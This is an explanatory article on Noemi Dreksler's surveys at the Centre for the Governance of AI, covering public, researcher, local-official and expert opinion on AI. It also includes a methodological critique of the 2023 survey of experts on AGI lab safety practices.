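# Noemi Dreksler's surveys of public and expert opinion on AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI

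## Dreksler's role and GovAI's surveys before 2023

Noemi Dreksler is a senior research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit that studies how governments, companies and other institutions should manage artificial intelligence. Before she moved to GovAI's risk management team, she led its surveys of opinion on AI among the general public, machine learning researchers, local officials in the United States and AI safety specialists. According to her GovAI staff page, she has a first degree in psychology and philosophy from Oxford, a master's in organisational psychology from University College London and a doctorate in experimental psychology from Oxford.

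Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford working on the international politics of AI, founded GovAI in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute. It succeeded two smaller research groups, at Yale and Oxford, and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Ben Garfinkel now leads it. GovAI's research focuses on security threats from general-purpose AI, and much of its work concerns regulation, company practice and international coordination. Its opinion research goes back to its early days. In 2019, its *About us* page listed public opinion, law, international security and the history of technology among the angles from which its staff studied AI.

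Baobao Zhang, the political scientist who ran GovAI's first large surveys, gave two reasons for surveying the public about AI in her handbook chapter *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021). She argued that the public has a stake in the technology and so deserves a voice in policy, and that knowing people's attitudes helps to anticipate what they will do as voters and consumers. She and Dafoe had already made the second point in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), their report on the 2018 survey. They noted that public sentiment had shaped American debates on immigration, free trade and climate change, and they expected it to matter more in AI policy over time. Dreksler later added a third reason, which is that surveys can monitor social effects that are hard to measure in other ways. She is also cautious about using surveys to predict behaviour. *What Does the Public Think About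 AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who support a use of AI may not intend to use it themselves, and that people's opposition to a use may never affect how they vote.

### The 2018 survey of US adults

Dreksler did not help write up GovAI's first national survey, which Zhang and Dafoe wrote up alone. Later GovAI surveys reuse its questions. The polling firm YouGov carried out the fieldwork between 6 and 14 June 2018, and Zhang and Dafoe published the results in January 2019.

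They wanted a representative sample, meaning one that matches a population on traits such as age, gender and education. According to GovAI's *Appendix A* to the report, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept the 2,000 who best matched a target group on gender, age, race and education. It had drawn that target group from the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Matching can only correct for measured traits, and people who agree to take a poll may differ from others of the same age and education in ways that no census records, such as their interest in technology.

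After matching, YouGov weighted the sample, counting some answers more than others to correct for groups with too many or too few people in it. If a sample of 100 had 60 women and 40 men but the population were evenly split, each woman's answer would get a weight of 0.83 (50 divided by 60) and each man's a weight of 1.25 (50 divided by 40). In the 2018 survey, 35% of women and 47% of men supported the development of AI. At those rates, the sample in this example would show 39.8% support before weighting and 41% after. YouGov's actual weights corrected for several traits at once, including region and vote in the 2016 presidential election.

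Zhang and Dafoe chose breadth over depth because few people had studied the subject. They gave respondents a short definition of AI with five examples of its use, then asked whether they supported its development. Of the respondents, 41% supported it, 22% opposed it, and the rest took neither side or did not know. Other questions covered workplace automation, rivalry with China, trust in institutions and thirteen "governance challenges", such as surveillance and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Respondents rated all thirteen as important. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and 49% had as much in the US military. They had the least confidence in Facebook. In one experiment, information about the risks of an arms race with China slightly lowered support for more military investment in AI, but neither a nationalist message nor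 a warning about danger to humanity made a difference. Zhang and Dafoe's later conference paper, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, was based on the answers about governance and trust.

Opinions differed most by education, income, gender and experience with computers. For example, 57% of college graduates supported developing AI, compared with 29% of people with a high school education or less.

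Questions of this kind often use an agreement scale, with answers ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers can report the share who agree, or convert the answers to numbers from −2 to 2 and take the average. If four people in ten strongly agree, four somewhat agree, one is neutral and one somewhat disagrees, then 80% agree and the mean is 1.1. The mean doesn't show how the answers are spread, since a group split evenly between strong agreement and strong disagreement has a mean of 0, as does a group in which everyone is neutral.

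Agreement scales also invite acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Suppose a pollster reads "AI needs more rules" to half of a sample and "AI needs no more rules" to the other half. If 70% agree with the first and 45% with the second, the total is 115%, so at least 15 points of that agreement must come from something other than settled opinion. The question on support for developing AI offered support and opposition side by side, but the 82% of Americans who agreed that AI and robots require careful management were responding to a statement.

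Zhang and Dafoe described their findings as "more suggestive than conclusive". But the findings have become more valuable over time, because they record American opinion more than four years before the release of ChatGPT and others can repeat the questions word for word. Zhang and Dafoe took the careful-management question from a 2017 European Union survey, which allowed comparison with European opinion, and they put their data and code online.

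### The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers

GovAI's next large survey was of people who build AI. Employers need these people, which gives them a kind of influence that the public lacks. In the summer of 2018, for example, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Defense Department computer vision project. Dreksler co-authored all three papers that came out of the survey but was not the first author of any of them.

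The team invited researchers with papers at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading conferences in the field, along with people who had answered a similar survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2016. The main fieldwork ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019. Some respondents received a questionnaire with questions missing, and the team sent them a corrected one in March 2020. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. The forecasting paper gives the rate as 20% because it divides the same 524 responses by only the 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences.

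The low response rate could have skewed the results, so the researchers looked up public information on 446 randomly chosen non-respondents. Respondents were more often academics (80% against 68%) and more often doctoral students (33% against 20%), and they had fewer citations. People interested in AI policy may well have been more likely to respond, but the researchers could not check this with public records.

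GovAI's 2023 survey of safety experts used a purposive sample, meaning that researchers picked people for their knowledge instead of inviting everybody on a list. Similarly, a hospital might ask ten nurses known for their work on infection about a new hand-washing rule. If nine approved, the hospital would learn something useful about the rule, but it couldn't conclude that 90% of all nurses approve.

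*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), the first of the three papers, covers the researchers' views on policy. It found that 68% wanted the field to give AI safety, broadly defined, a higher priority than it had. Most favoured sharing research openly, but 59% supported review before publication for work with some chance of doing harm. While 84% thought that authors must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.

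The researchers' views on military work depended on its purpose. 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 6% for logistics software. If their own organisation took up such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, though they might not follow through. The researchers differed most from the public in their trust in the armed forces. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, while the public had given it 1.56 in 2018. The researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, with averages of 1.74 and 1.06. The wording differed somewhat between the two surveys, so the size of these gaps is less certain than their direction.

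Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Mobile*, used the same survey to study migration. Among researchers living outside the United States, 58% saw a greater than 25% chance that they would move there for work or study within three years. Britain came next, at 35%. Because the threshold was only 25%, these figures describe where people would consider going more than where they were about to go. Among researchers living in the United States, 69% called visa and immigration problems a serious hindrance to good AI research in the country, compared with 44% in Britain and 29% in Canada.

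### What the researchers forecast

The third paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), reports a survey on when AI would reach human level, defined as machines together performing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought this had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years.

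Either way, each person supplied three points, and the team fitted a gamma distribution to them. The shape of a gamma curve depends on two numbers, so the team took the median of each across 289 respondents and drew a single curve for the group. That curve gives a 5% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2060. The team acknowledges a flaw in this method, which is that a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually and so can't represent the view that human-level AI may never arrive.

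The American public had expected such machines much sooner. In 2018, under a similar definition, the median respondent gave a 54% chance of their arriving within ten years. The researchers' forecasts also varied with how they gave them, as those who named years gave markedly earlier dates than those who named probabilities. Zhang and colleagues put the difference at 57%, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to a difference of about 43%. They also ask anyone who cites these regressions to add that none of the results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, Grace and colleagues had found the same effect in 2016, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

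The overall forecast hardly changed in three years, from 2058 in the 2016 survey, reanalysed by the same method, to 2060 in the 2019 survey. Among the 49 people whose answers the team could match across both surveys, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group is too small to rule out chance. The median respondent put a 20% chance on the long-run effect on humanity being "extremely good" and 2% on it being "extremely bad", for which the survey gave human extinction as an example.

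Forecasts for narrower achievements did change. The 2019 respondents expected earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of the 18 milestones that appear in both surveys, even though the 2019 criterion was harder to satisfy. Respondents in 2016 estimated when a leading laboratory could achieve each milestone if it chose to, while those in 2019 estimated when someone would achieve it and make it public.

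| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 survey | 50% date in the 2019 survey | Outcome by early 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat top players at poker | 2021 | Not asked | Achieved, July 2019 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2033 | 2024 | Achieved, March 2020 |
| Beat the best players at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2022 | Not achieved |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2059 | 2034 | Not achieved |

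The researchers made their Atari forecasts only five or six months before the announcement, yet they didn't expect the result until 2024. An average of about 37 people answered for each milestone, so any single date is rough. Among the 20 respondents who named years for mathematics, the median forecast gave AI an even chance of routinely and autonomously proving theorems fit for top journals within 20 years, or by about 2039. Progress has since been much faster than that forecast implied. By 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reached gold-medal-level scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which requires full written proofs.

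## The public and local officials on managing AI, 2017 to 2023

In early 2023 Dreksler led a survey of 13,350 members of the public in the United States and ten European countries, a much larger sample than in GovAI's 2018 survey. She ran it with colleagues at GovAI, three American universities and the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. That April, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues published the first results, which covered a single question, in *Preliminary Survey Results*. They found that 91% of respondents agreed that AI requires careful management, and concluded that this view was becoming more common and more firmly held in the United States and Europe. The evidence for this is fairly good for the United States but much weaker for Europe.

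Two authors changed jobs during the project. Allan Dafoe joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Michael Horowitz took leave from the University of Pennsylvania to work at the US Defense Department. Neither saw the data before publication or could veto the survey, and Dreksler had the final say on its content.

### How the eleven-country survey worked

YouGov surveyed 4,000 American adults online between 17 January and 8 February 2023. Deltapoll, a British polling firm, surveyed adults in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom between 17 January and 28 February. The team included two attention checks to catch people who were answering without reading, and dropped only those who failed both. In Europe this removed 1,150 of 10,500 people, or 11%, and left 9,350.

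The questionnaire defined AI as computer systems that do work or make decisions that normally require human intelligence, and that can do so without explicit human instructions. Respondents rated how far they agreed that "Artificial Intelligence (AI) is a technology that requires careful management". They could totally agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, totally disagree or say that they didn't know. With no neutral option, anyone with mixed feelings had to lean one way or choose "I don't know".

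YouGov matched and weighted the American sample much as it had in 2018, but also corrected for how people voted in the 2020 presidential election. For Europe, the team used raking, which adjusts the weights to fit a country's known age distribution, then its gender distribution, and repeats until both fit. The team then weighted each country by its population. This mattered because a third of the European respondents lived in the United Kingdom, which has only about a sixth of the ten countries' people.

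### The rise in agreement

Dreksler and colleagues used GovAI's 2018 survey for their US comparisons and a 2017 Eurobarometer survey for their European ones. The Eurobarometer is the European Union's regular series of opinion polls, and the careful-management question comes from the 2017 survey. The "tend to agree" figures below are the share who agreed at all minus the share who totally agreed.

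| | Totally agree | Tend to agree | All who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | 52% | 31% | 83% |
| United States, 2023 | 71% | 20% | 91% |
| Europe, 2017 | 53% | 35% | 88% |
| Europe, 2023 | 68% | 24% | 92% |

In both places, the share of people who answered "tend to agree" fell by 11 points, while the share who answered "totally agree" rose by 15 points or more. Most people already agreed in 2017 and 2018, so total agreement could not rise much, and the larger change was in how strongly people agreed.

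Total agreement among Americans rose by 8 points, while the share who answered "I don't know" fell by 6. Disagreement can therefore have fallen by only about 2 points, so the net shift was mostly from "I don't know" to agreement. Disagreement was already rare in 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe put it at 6%. (They also put total agreement that year at 82%, one point below the 2018 figure in the 2023 comparison.)

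### Does the trend reflect a change of opinion?

A statement like this one invites acquiescence bias, as Dreksler and colleagues conceded in a footnote. They argued that because the wording had stayed constant, a rise in agreement still points to a real shift in opinion, even if the level of agreement is inflated.

The reply works as long as the habit of agreeing is stable. Suppose that half of the people who don't hold the view agree with the statement anyway. Of the 83% who agreed in 2018, 66 points would then be people who hold the view and 17 would be people who agree out of habit. Of the 91% who agreed in 2023, the figures would be 82 and 9. The true rise would be 16 points, twice the measured one. On this assumption, 91% is too high an estimate of how many Americans hold the view, but acquiescence doesn't explain the increase.

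The wording changed slightly between the surveys. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned each American respondent to one of three versions of the statement, which referred to AI, to robots, or to both. The 2018 figure pools all three, while the 2023 question was about AI alone. Zhang and Dafoe found no statistically significant difference between the versions, but with 2,000 people split three ways, they could easily have missed a real difference of about 4 points. Such a difference could explain only part of the American rise of 8 points, and a much smaller share of the rise of 19 points in total agreement. YouGov also ran both surveys with similar methods, so the American comparison is reasonably reliable.

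The European comparison has more problems. The 2017 statement was "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management", and agreement in Europe rose by only 4 points. The American experiment could have missed a wording effect of about that size. It also took place in another country and before ChatGPT, which may have changed what people picture when they hear "AI".

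The two European surveys also differed in coverage, as the 2017 Eurobarometer included all 28 countries then in the European Union and GovAI's survey included ten of them. This probably matters less than the number of countries suggests, because those ten had about four-fifths of the Union's population. For the other 18 to account for the whole 4-point difference, agreement there would have had to be about 22 points lower than in the ten. Even in Croatia and Portugal, where agreement was later among the lowest in the Union, about 84% and 85% of people agreed in 2017.

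A more serious difference is how people were interviewed. Interviewers for the 2017 Eurobarometer spoke to people face to face, according to Innovators Magazine's *Robots prove popular with Europeans*, while Deltapoll's respondents appear to have answered online. People often find it harder to disagree with someone in person, which would have raised agreement in 2017 and hidden part of any later rise. But people who read a list of answers on a screen tend to choose from the top, where "totally agree" was, whereas people who hear a list tend to choose from the end. A move from interviews to screens could therefore have produced some of the growth in total agreement even if no one's opinion had changed.

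### The 2024 Eurobarometer

A later survey gives a better test of the European trend. In April and May 2024, interviewers put the 2017 statement, including its mention of robots, to people in all 27 European Union countries. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports that 84% of the 26,415 respondents agreed, 4 points fewer than in 2017. It also reports that 51% totally agreed, down from 53%, and 12% disagreed, up 5 points. Agreement fell in 20 of the 27 countries.

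This survey is a closer match to the 2017 survey than GovAI's was, because it used the same statement and most of the interviews were again face to face. The comparison isn't perfect either, though. The United Kingdom had left the Union, and interviewers in five countries did some interviews by video. The questionnaire was about AI at work, and its introduction mentioned ChatGPT and the monitoring of employees. Five of the nine statements in the set were new.

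It is more likely that the two kinds of survey produce different answers than that Europeans grew more insistent on careful management by early 2023 and then changed their minds within about fifteen months. Education may be one reason the answers differ. The European Commission found that people who had stayed longer in education were more likely to agree with the statement, and GovAI's European weights corrected for age, gender and country size but not for schooling. If Deltapoll's respondents were better educated than the public, the 2023 survey would have overstated agreement.

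Older Eurobarometers also make the high level of agreement look less remarkable. Before 2017, the statement was about robots alone. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that 89% of respondents agreed in 2014 that robots require careful management, down from 91% in 2012. Juretzki's *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*, a set of European Commission slides, gives the same figure for 2014 and the same two-point fall. Because about nine in ten Europeans already agreed with the statement a decade before ChatGPT, when it concerned a different technology, the high agreement is weak evidence of their views on AI in particular.

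### What people agree to

The question about "careful management" does not specify a policy or who should do the managing. Someone who wants to ban certain systems can agree that AI needs such management, and so can someone who thinks companies should test their products and governments should not intervene. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledged that developers, policymakers and others still had to work out what kind of management or regulation would satisfy the public.

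People who are enthusiastic about AI seem to want careful management at least as much as sceptics do. In the 2024 Eurobarometer, 94% of Danes agreed that robots and AI require careful management, and 84% said that they are a good thing for society, the highest share in the Union. In Romania, only 67% agreed about careful management, the lowest share in the Union, and only 53% thought the technologies were good for society. Among individuals, managers and people with more education were more likely than others to agree with both statements.

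The phrase is so open that people who quote the result can supply their own meaning. In its press release on the 2024 findings, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission said that 84% of Europeans think AI requires careful management "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace". The statement that people had responded to did not mention privacy, transparency or work. The survey asked about those subjects separately, and 82% thought that rules to protect workers' privacy would be important, while 75% thought the same of more transparency when employers use digital technologies in personnel decisions. Support was lowest, at 72%, for limits on the automated monitoring of employees. Answers like these are more useful to a government than the 84% because they show how support varies between rules.

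### The unpublished part of the survey

The 2023 survey asked many questions besides the one on careful management. Dreksler and colleagues promised a full report on the rest, including which problems with AI people knew of and worried about most, and what effects they expected from it over the coming decades. They also promised breakdowns by demographic group and by familiarity with AI, as well as the survey materials and code. GovAI's page for Dreksler covers her publications into 2026 but lists only the preliminary post from the survey.

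The most valuable missing analysis is of the 775 Americans who answered in both 2018 and 2023. Comparing two separate samples can show that the average changed, but not which people changed their answers. If agreement rises from 83% to 91%, everyone who originally agreed may still agree and some undecided people may have joined them, or many people may have switched in both directions. Comparing the same people's answers in both years would distinguish these cases. It would also show whether the people who chose "tend to agree" in 2018 were the ones who chose "totally agree" in 2023, as the totals suggest.

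Such a panel has its own weaknesses. The 775 were only 39% of the original 2,000, and people still taking a polling firm's surveys after five years may be more interested in public affairs than those who dropped out. But the comparison would at least remove one source of doubt about the American trend. In their 2025 review of polling on AI, Dreksler and colleagues listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field.

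### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

In a second project, Sophia Hatz, Dreksler, Kevin Wei and Baobao Zhang surveyed local elected officials in the United States about AI policy, reaching 524 in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Local governments buy AI systems for policing and public services, and some already restrict them. San Francisco, for example, barred its agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. Many state and federal politicians also begin their careers in local office.

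Support among the officials for government regulation of AI, a more definite proposal than careful management, rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. If both groups were simple random samples, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points, so it is unlikely to explain the 18-point rise.

| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 points |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 points |
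| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 points |

Support for regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. Democrats had less room to move, and the parties look more alike when compared by how much the share who did not support regulation shrank. That share fell by 44% among Republicans and 36% among Democrats. Because support rose within both parties, a change in the balance of Republicans and Democrats in the sample can't explain the overall increase.

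The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but they also hoped for gains in innovation and infrastructure. Most supported specific policies on data privacy, unemployment caused by AI, and the safety and fairness of AI systems, though Democrats did so more consistently than Republicans. Many felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about AI. Their support for regulation in general is therefore easier to interpret than their support for any one measure, since an official can believe that government should act without knowing what would work.

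GovAI describes the study as one of officials' views before and after the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in November 2022, about halfway between the two waves, so it is a plausible cause of the change. The officials' survey is better suited to detecting such an effect than the survey of the public, whose American baseline was more than four years old when ChatGPT appeared. But the timing does not prove that ChatGPT was responsible, because other events in the same period could also have changed officials' views. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, and thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, when the second wave began, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee to regulate the industry. Some of these events were reactions to ChatGPT, so if the Senate hearing persuaded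 an official, that could be counted as an indirect effect of ChatGPT or as an effect of politics.

The surveys can't show whether ChatGPT's release changed officials' minds. All the officials lived through the same events, so there is no comparison group that ChatGPT did not reach. Only one survey wave came before its release, so support may already have been rising in 2021 and early 2022. The totals can also change even if no official changes their mind, because local elections replaced some officeholders between the two waves and the news may have made officials who already worried about AI more willing to answer a survey about it.

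## The 2023 expert survey on safety practices at AI companies

In spring 2023 GovAI also asked specialists what "careful management" of AI should require of AI companies. Jonas Schuett, a GovAI researcher, led the project, and Dreksler was the second of its seven authors. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the views of 51 experts on 50 possible safety practices. On average, they agreed with every one. The survey is good evidence of which practices this group favoured in principle, but much weaker evidence of what they would accept in detail. The paper's own tables do not support one of its headline claims, that company staff agreed with the practices more than outsiders did.

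The questionnaire was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The term "AGI labs" covered companies with the stated goal of building AGI (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic), plus Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. In the team's simple model of how company habits become law, companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators turn the standards into law. The survey was mainly meant to help best practices emerge.

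### The experts and the questionnaire

The team built a purposive sample by choosing sectors, then organisations within them, then people within those organisations, and finally adding some individuals from elsewhere. It judged expertise by people's publications and roles, and also considered whether they were likely to take part. Of the 92 people invited, 51 (55%) responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023, compared with 17% in GovAI's 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. The higher rate offers limited reassurance about the sample, because Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew.

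Of the 51 respondents, 25 (49%) worked at AGI labs. The paper reports 43.9%, which is the labs' share of the 57 answers, since respondents could choose more than one sector. Academia received 13 answers, think tanks and nonprofits together received another 13, and government received none.

Thirty-three respondents let the team publish their names. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder. Eleven of the 33 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. Since roughly half of the lab staff stayed anonymous, outsiders can't tell what share of the "AGI labs" respondents worked at Google DeepMind.

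The 50 statements came from what labs were already doing, what they had said they would do, proposals in the research literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Everyone had to answer 30 of them. The other 20 were optional, and 36 to 39 people answered each. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50.

Most statements were worded like "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". In a third-party model audit, an organisation independent of the developer examines the model. Respondents rated their agreement from −2 to 2 or chose "I don't know".

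For each statement, the team reported the share of respondents who agreed and the mean agreement. They included "I don't know" answers in the total when calculating the share, but excluded them from the mean. For example, 44 people strongly agreed that labs should run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do seriously harmful things, such as manipulate people. Six somewhat agreed and one didn't know. The share who agreed was therefore 50 out of 51, or 98%, and the mean was (44 × 2 + 6 × 1) ÷ 50 = 1.88.

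Leaving out the "don't know" answers changes the results more where many people were unsure. Thirteen of the 51 respondents didn't know whether labs should adopt "enterprise risk management", a company-wide system for handling risk. Among all respondents, 57% agreed that labs should, compared with 76% of those with an opinion. The team thought that many respondents didn't know the term, and wrote that it should have explained the term better.

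### What the experts agreed on

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. For each of seven practices, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed. The five practices with the highest means are listed first in the table below. They include red teaming, in which people deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses.

| Practice | Number answering | Agreed | Disagreed | Mean agreement |
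|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 51 | 98% | 0% | 1.90 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 51 | 98% | 0% | 1.88 |
| Third-party model audits | 51 | 98% | 2% | 1.80 |
| Safety restrictions on use | 51 | 98% | 0% | 1.80 |
| Red teaming by outsiders | 51 | 98% | 2% | 1.76 |
| Pausing development of dangerous models | 51 | 92% | 4% | 1.61 |
| Enterprise risk management | 51 | 57% | 6% | 1.00 |
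| Scrutiny by researchers from other labs | 39 | 59% | 15% | 0.72 |
| Avoiding jumps in capability | 37 | 57% | 16% | 0.64 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 38 | 42% | 13% | 0.44 |

The paper also reports that a majority agreed with 98% of the practices, meaning 49 of the 50. The exception was the statement "AGI labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models", with which 16 of 38 people agreed. Only five disagreed, while 11 were neutral and six didn't know. The statement was optional, and another 13 people skipped it. Support among the full group would have been 57% if all 13 had agreed and 31% if none had, so the survey can't establish whether most of these experts favoured it.

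Schuett and colleagues suggested that some respondents may have thought notification infeasible rather than undesirable. On 5 May, while the survey was still open, they held a workshop for the people they had invited to take it, and participants raised antitrust concerns about practices that require labs to cooperate. Those concerns may partly explain the responses, but the researchers didn't ask respondents for their reasons.

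The statement that drew the most disagreement was that labs should not deploy models "much more capable than any existing models", though only six of 37 people disagreed with it. Following it would have restricted leading companies more than almost anything else on the list, since a company with a large lead would have had to hold its model back.

Of the survey's 2,285 ratings, 4.5% expressed disagreement, so the survey shows little about which practices these experts would reject, and its ranking of the practices is more useful. Practices that a company could carry out before or after releasing a model ranked highest. Practices that involved telling rivals, government bodies or the people a model might harm about its release ranked lower.

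Respondents also suggested 50 practices that were not on the list, including whistleblower protection, caps on model size, and tracking how well models can automate AI research. Two respondents independently proposed a "merge-and-assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with another developer and help it if it comes close to building AGI safely.

### Did staff at AGI labs agree more?

According to the paper, respondents from AGI labs had a mean agreement of 1.54 across all the practices, significantly higher than the 1.16 for academia and 1.36 for civil society. The team inferred that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues repeated this claim in a heading of *New Survey*, GovAI's post about the survey. The result is striking because one might expect companies' own staff to be the most wary of new obligations. A regulator could cite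 it as evidence that the industry would accept such obligations.

The paper's appendix gives the mean for each sector on each of the 50 statements. Averaging those produces different figures.

| Sector | Mean stated in the text | Average of the 50 means in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| AGI labs | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Academia | 1.16 | 1.45 |
| Civil society | 1.36 | 1.34 |

According to the appendix figures, academics agreed very slightly more than lab staff, and all three groups were close together. Another appendix table compares lab staff with everyone else and shows how many people in each group rated each statement. When every rating is counted equally, lab staff and everyone else both averaged 1.44, so the discrepancy doesn't come from giving every statement equal weight when some had fewer answers.

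The paper reports an impossibly large test statistic, a U of 1,106,715, for the comparison between people from AI labs and people from civil society. The team used the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every rating from one group with every rating from the other and counts the pairs in which the first group's rating is higher, with ties counting as half. U therefore cannot exceed the number of pairs. With 25 people from labs, 13 from civil society and 50 statements, there are at most 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs.

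A mislabelled comparison doesn't seem to explain the number either. According to the appendix, lab staff gave 1,119 usable ratings and everyone else gave 895, so even a test of labs against all the others combined could not produce a U above 1,001,505. The U for labs against academia, 325,295, is possible, but the means reported with it also don't match the appendix.

Even a correctly calculated U would have overstated the evidence, because the test assumes that the ratings are independent and each person supplied up to 50 of them. Someone who tends to choose "strongly agree" will do so repeatedly, and the test counts each repetition as new evidence of a difference between the groups. It would have been better to average each person's ratings and compare the 25 averages in one group with the 13 in the other, although with so few people only a large difference would have been detectable.

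The claim that lab staff agreed more is therefore unreliable without a corrected analysis. Only the team can provide one, because it withheld respondents' sectors to protect their anonymity. The main findings don't depend on this comparison. They come from simple counts of answers, and the means calculated from those counts match the paper's for the practices discussed here.

Lab staff and other respondents may still differ on particular statements, and some differences would make sense. Lab staff were less supportive of pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities (a mean of 1.36, against 1.91 for everyone else) and of notifying a government body before deployment (0.55 against 1.23). They were more supportive of letting researchers from other labs examine their models (1.22 against 0.25). Each gap is more than twice its standard error, a measure of how much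 it would vary by chance. But only these three of the 50 gaps are that large, and chance alone would produce two or three. The paper's own tests found no significant difference on any single statement. A pause would burden the labs more than most of the other practices, so that gap would be most worth testing in a larger sample.

### The Unjournal's evaluations

In May 2025 The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the paper. In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report that both evaluators rated the paper highly and thought it valuable, and disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

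The first evaluator's main worry, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), was that safety-minded respondents were over-represented. The evaluator called this a key limitation and thought it especially important because more than 40% of respondents worked at AGI labs. Those are separate concerns, since working at a lab doesn't make someone safety-minded, and an engineer who ships products might well have been less enthusiastic about the practices. But the team had looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and several of the named Google DeepMind staff, such as Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna, are known for safety research. Their answers are a poor guide to what their colleagues on product teams would have said.

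Schuett and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that they had probably missed some leading experts and that those who responded may have differed from those who didn't. They suggested that later surveys include people from safety engineering and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But they argued that the field was small and that their 92 invitations had reached a large number of its leading experts. That is a reasonable defence of the survey as a measure of what AGI safety specialists thought in 2023, but not of what AI experts in general thought. The paper's phrase "leading experts" makes it easy to confuse the two groups.

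The second evaluator objected to how the team had chosen the statements. Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, quote the evaluator's concern that lab staff may just have been agreeing with practices taken from the labs. The evaluator wanted explicit criteria for including a statement, and the paper gives none. If the choice of statements had inflated lab staff's agreement in particular, they should have agreed more than the other respondents, but the appendix figures show that they didn't.

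The objection is stronger when applied to the list of practices. Agreement was highest for practices that companies had already started or announced. According to the team, labs were already carrying out risk assessments before deployment, working on dangerous-capability evaluations and using red teams, and OpenAI had said that it planned to commission outside audits. The team found no public sign that any lab had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team, and those items scored between 1.29 and 1.39. Perhaps people judge a practice more confidently once they have seen it working, or perhaps they find it easier to endorse one that requires little change.

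Both evaluators thought that the survey measured agreement in principle. The first evaluator asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits "if they significantly delayed product releases". The statements on those two practices didn't mention delays or other drawbacks. A few other statements named something a company would have to give up, such as continuing to develop a dangerous model, or having a significant fraction of its staff work on capabilities instead of safety. Workshop participants named the race between companies as an obstacle, along with the fear that a lab's record of known risks could be used against it in court.

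Schuett and colleagues agreed that abstract wording had probably raised agreement, but they called this "a feature, not a bug". They saw the survey as a way to find practices with broad support, which others could then work out in detail. This is a fair defence of using the survey to draw up a shortlist, and the scores vary enough to be useful for that. It is less convincing as support for the paper's claim of "consensus", because some statements left little to disagree with, such as that labs should set "appropriate" safety restrictions and take "adequate" measures against espionage.

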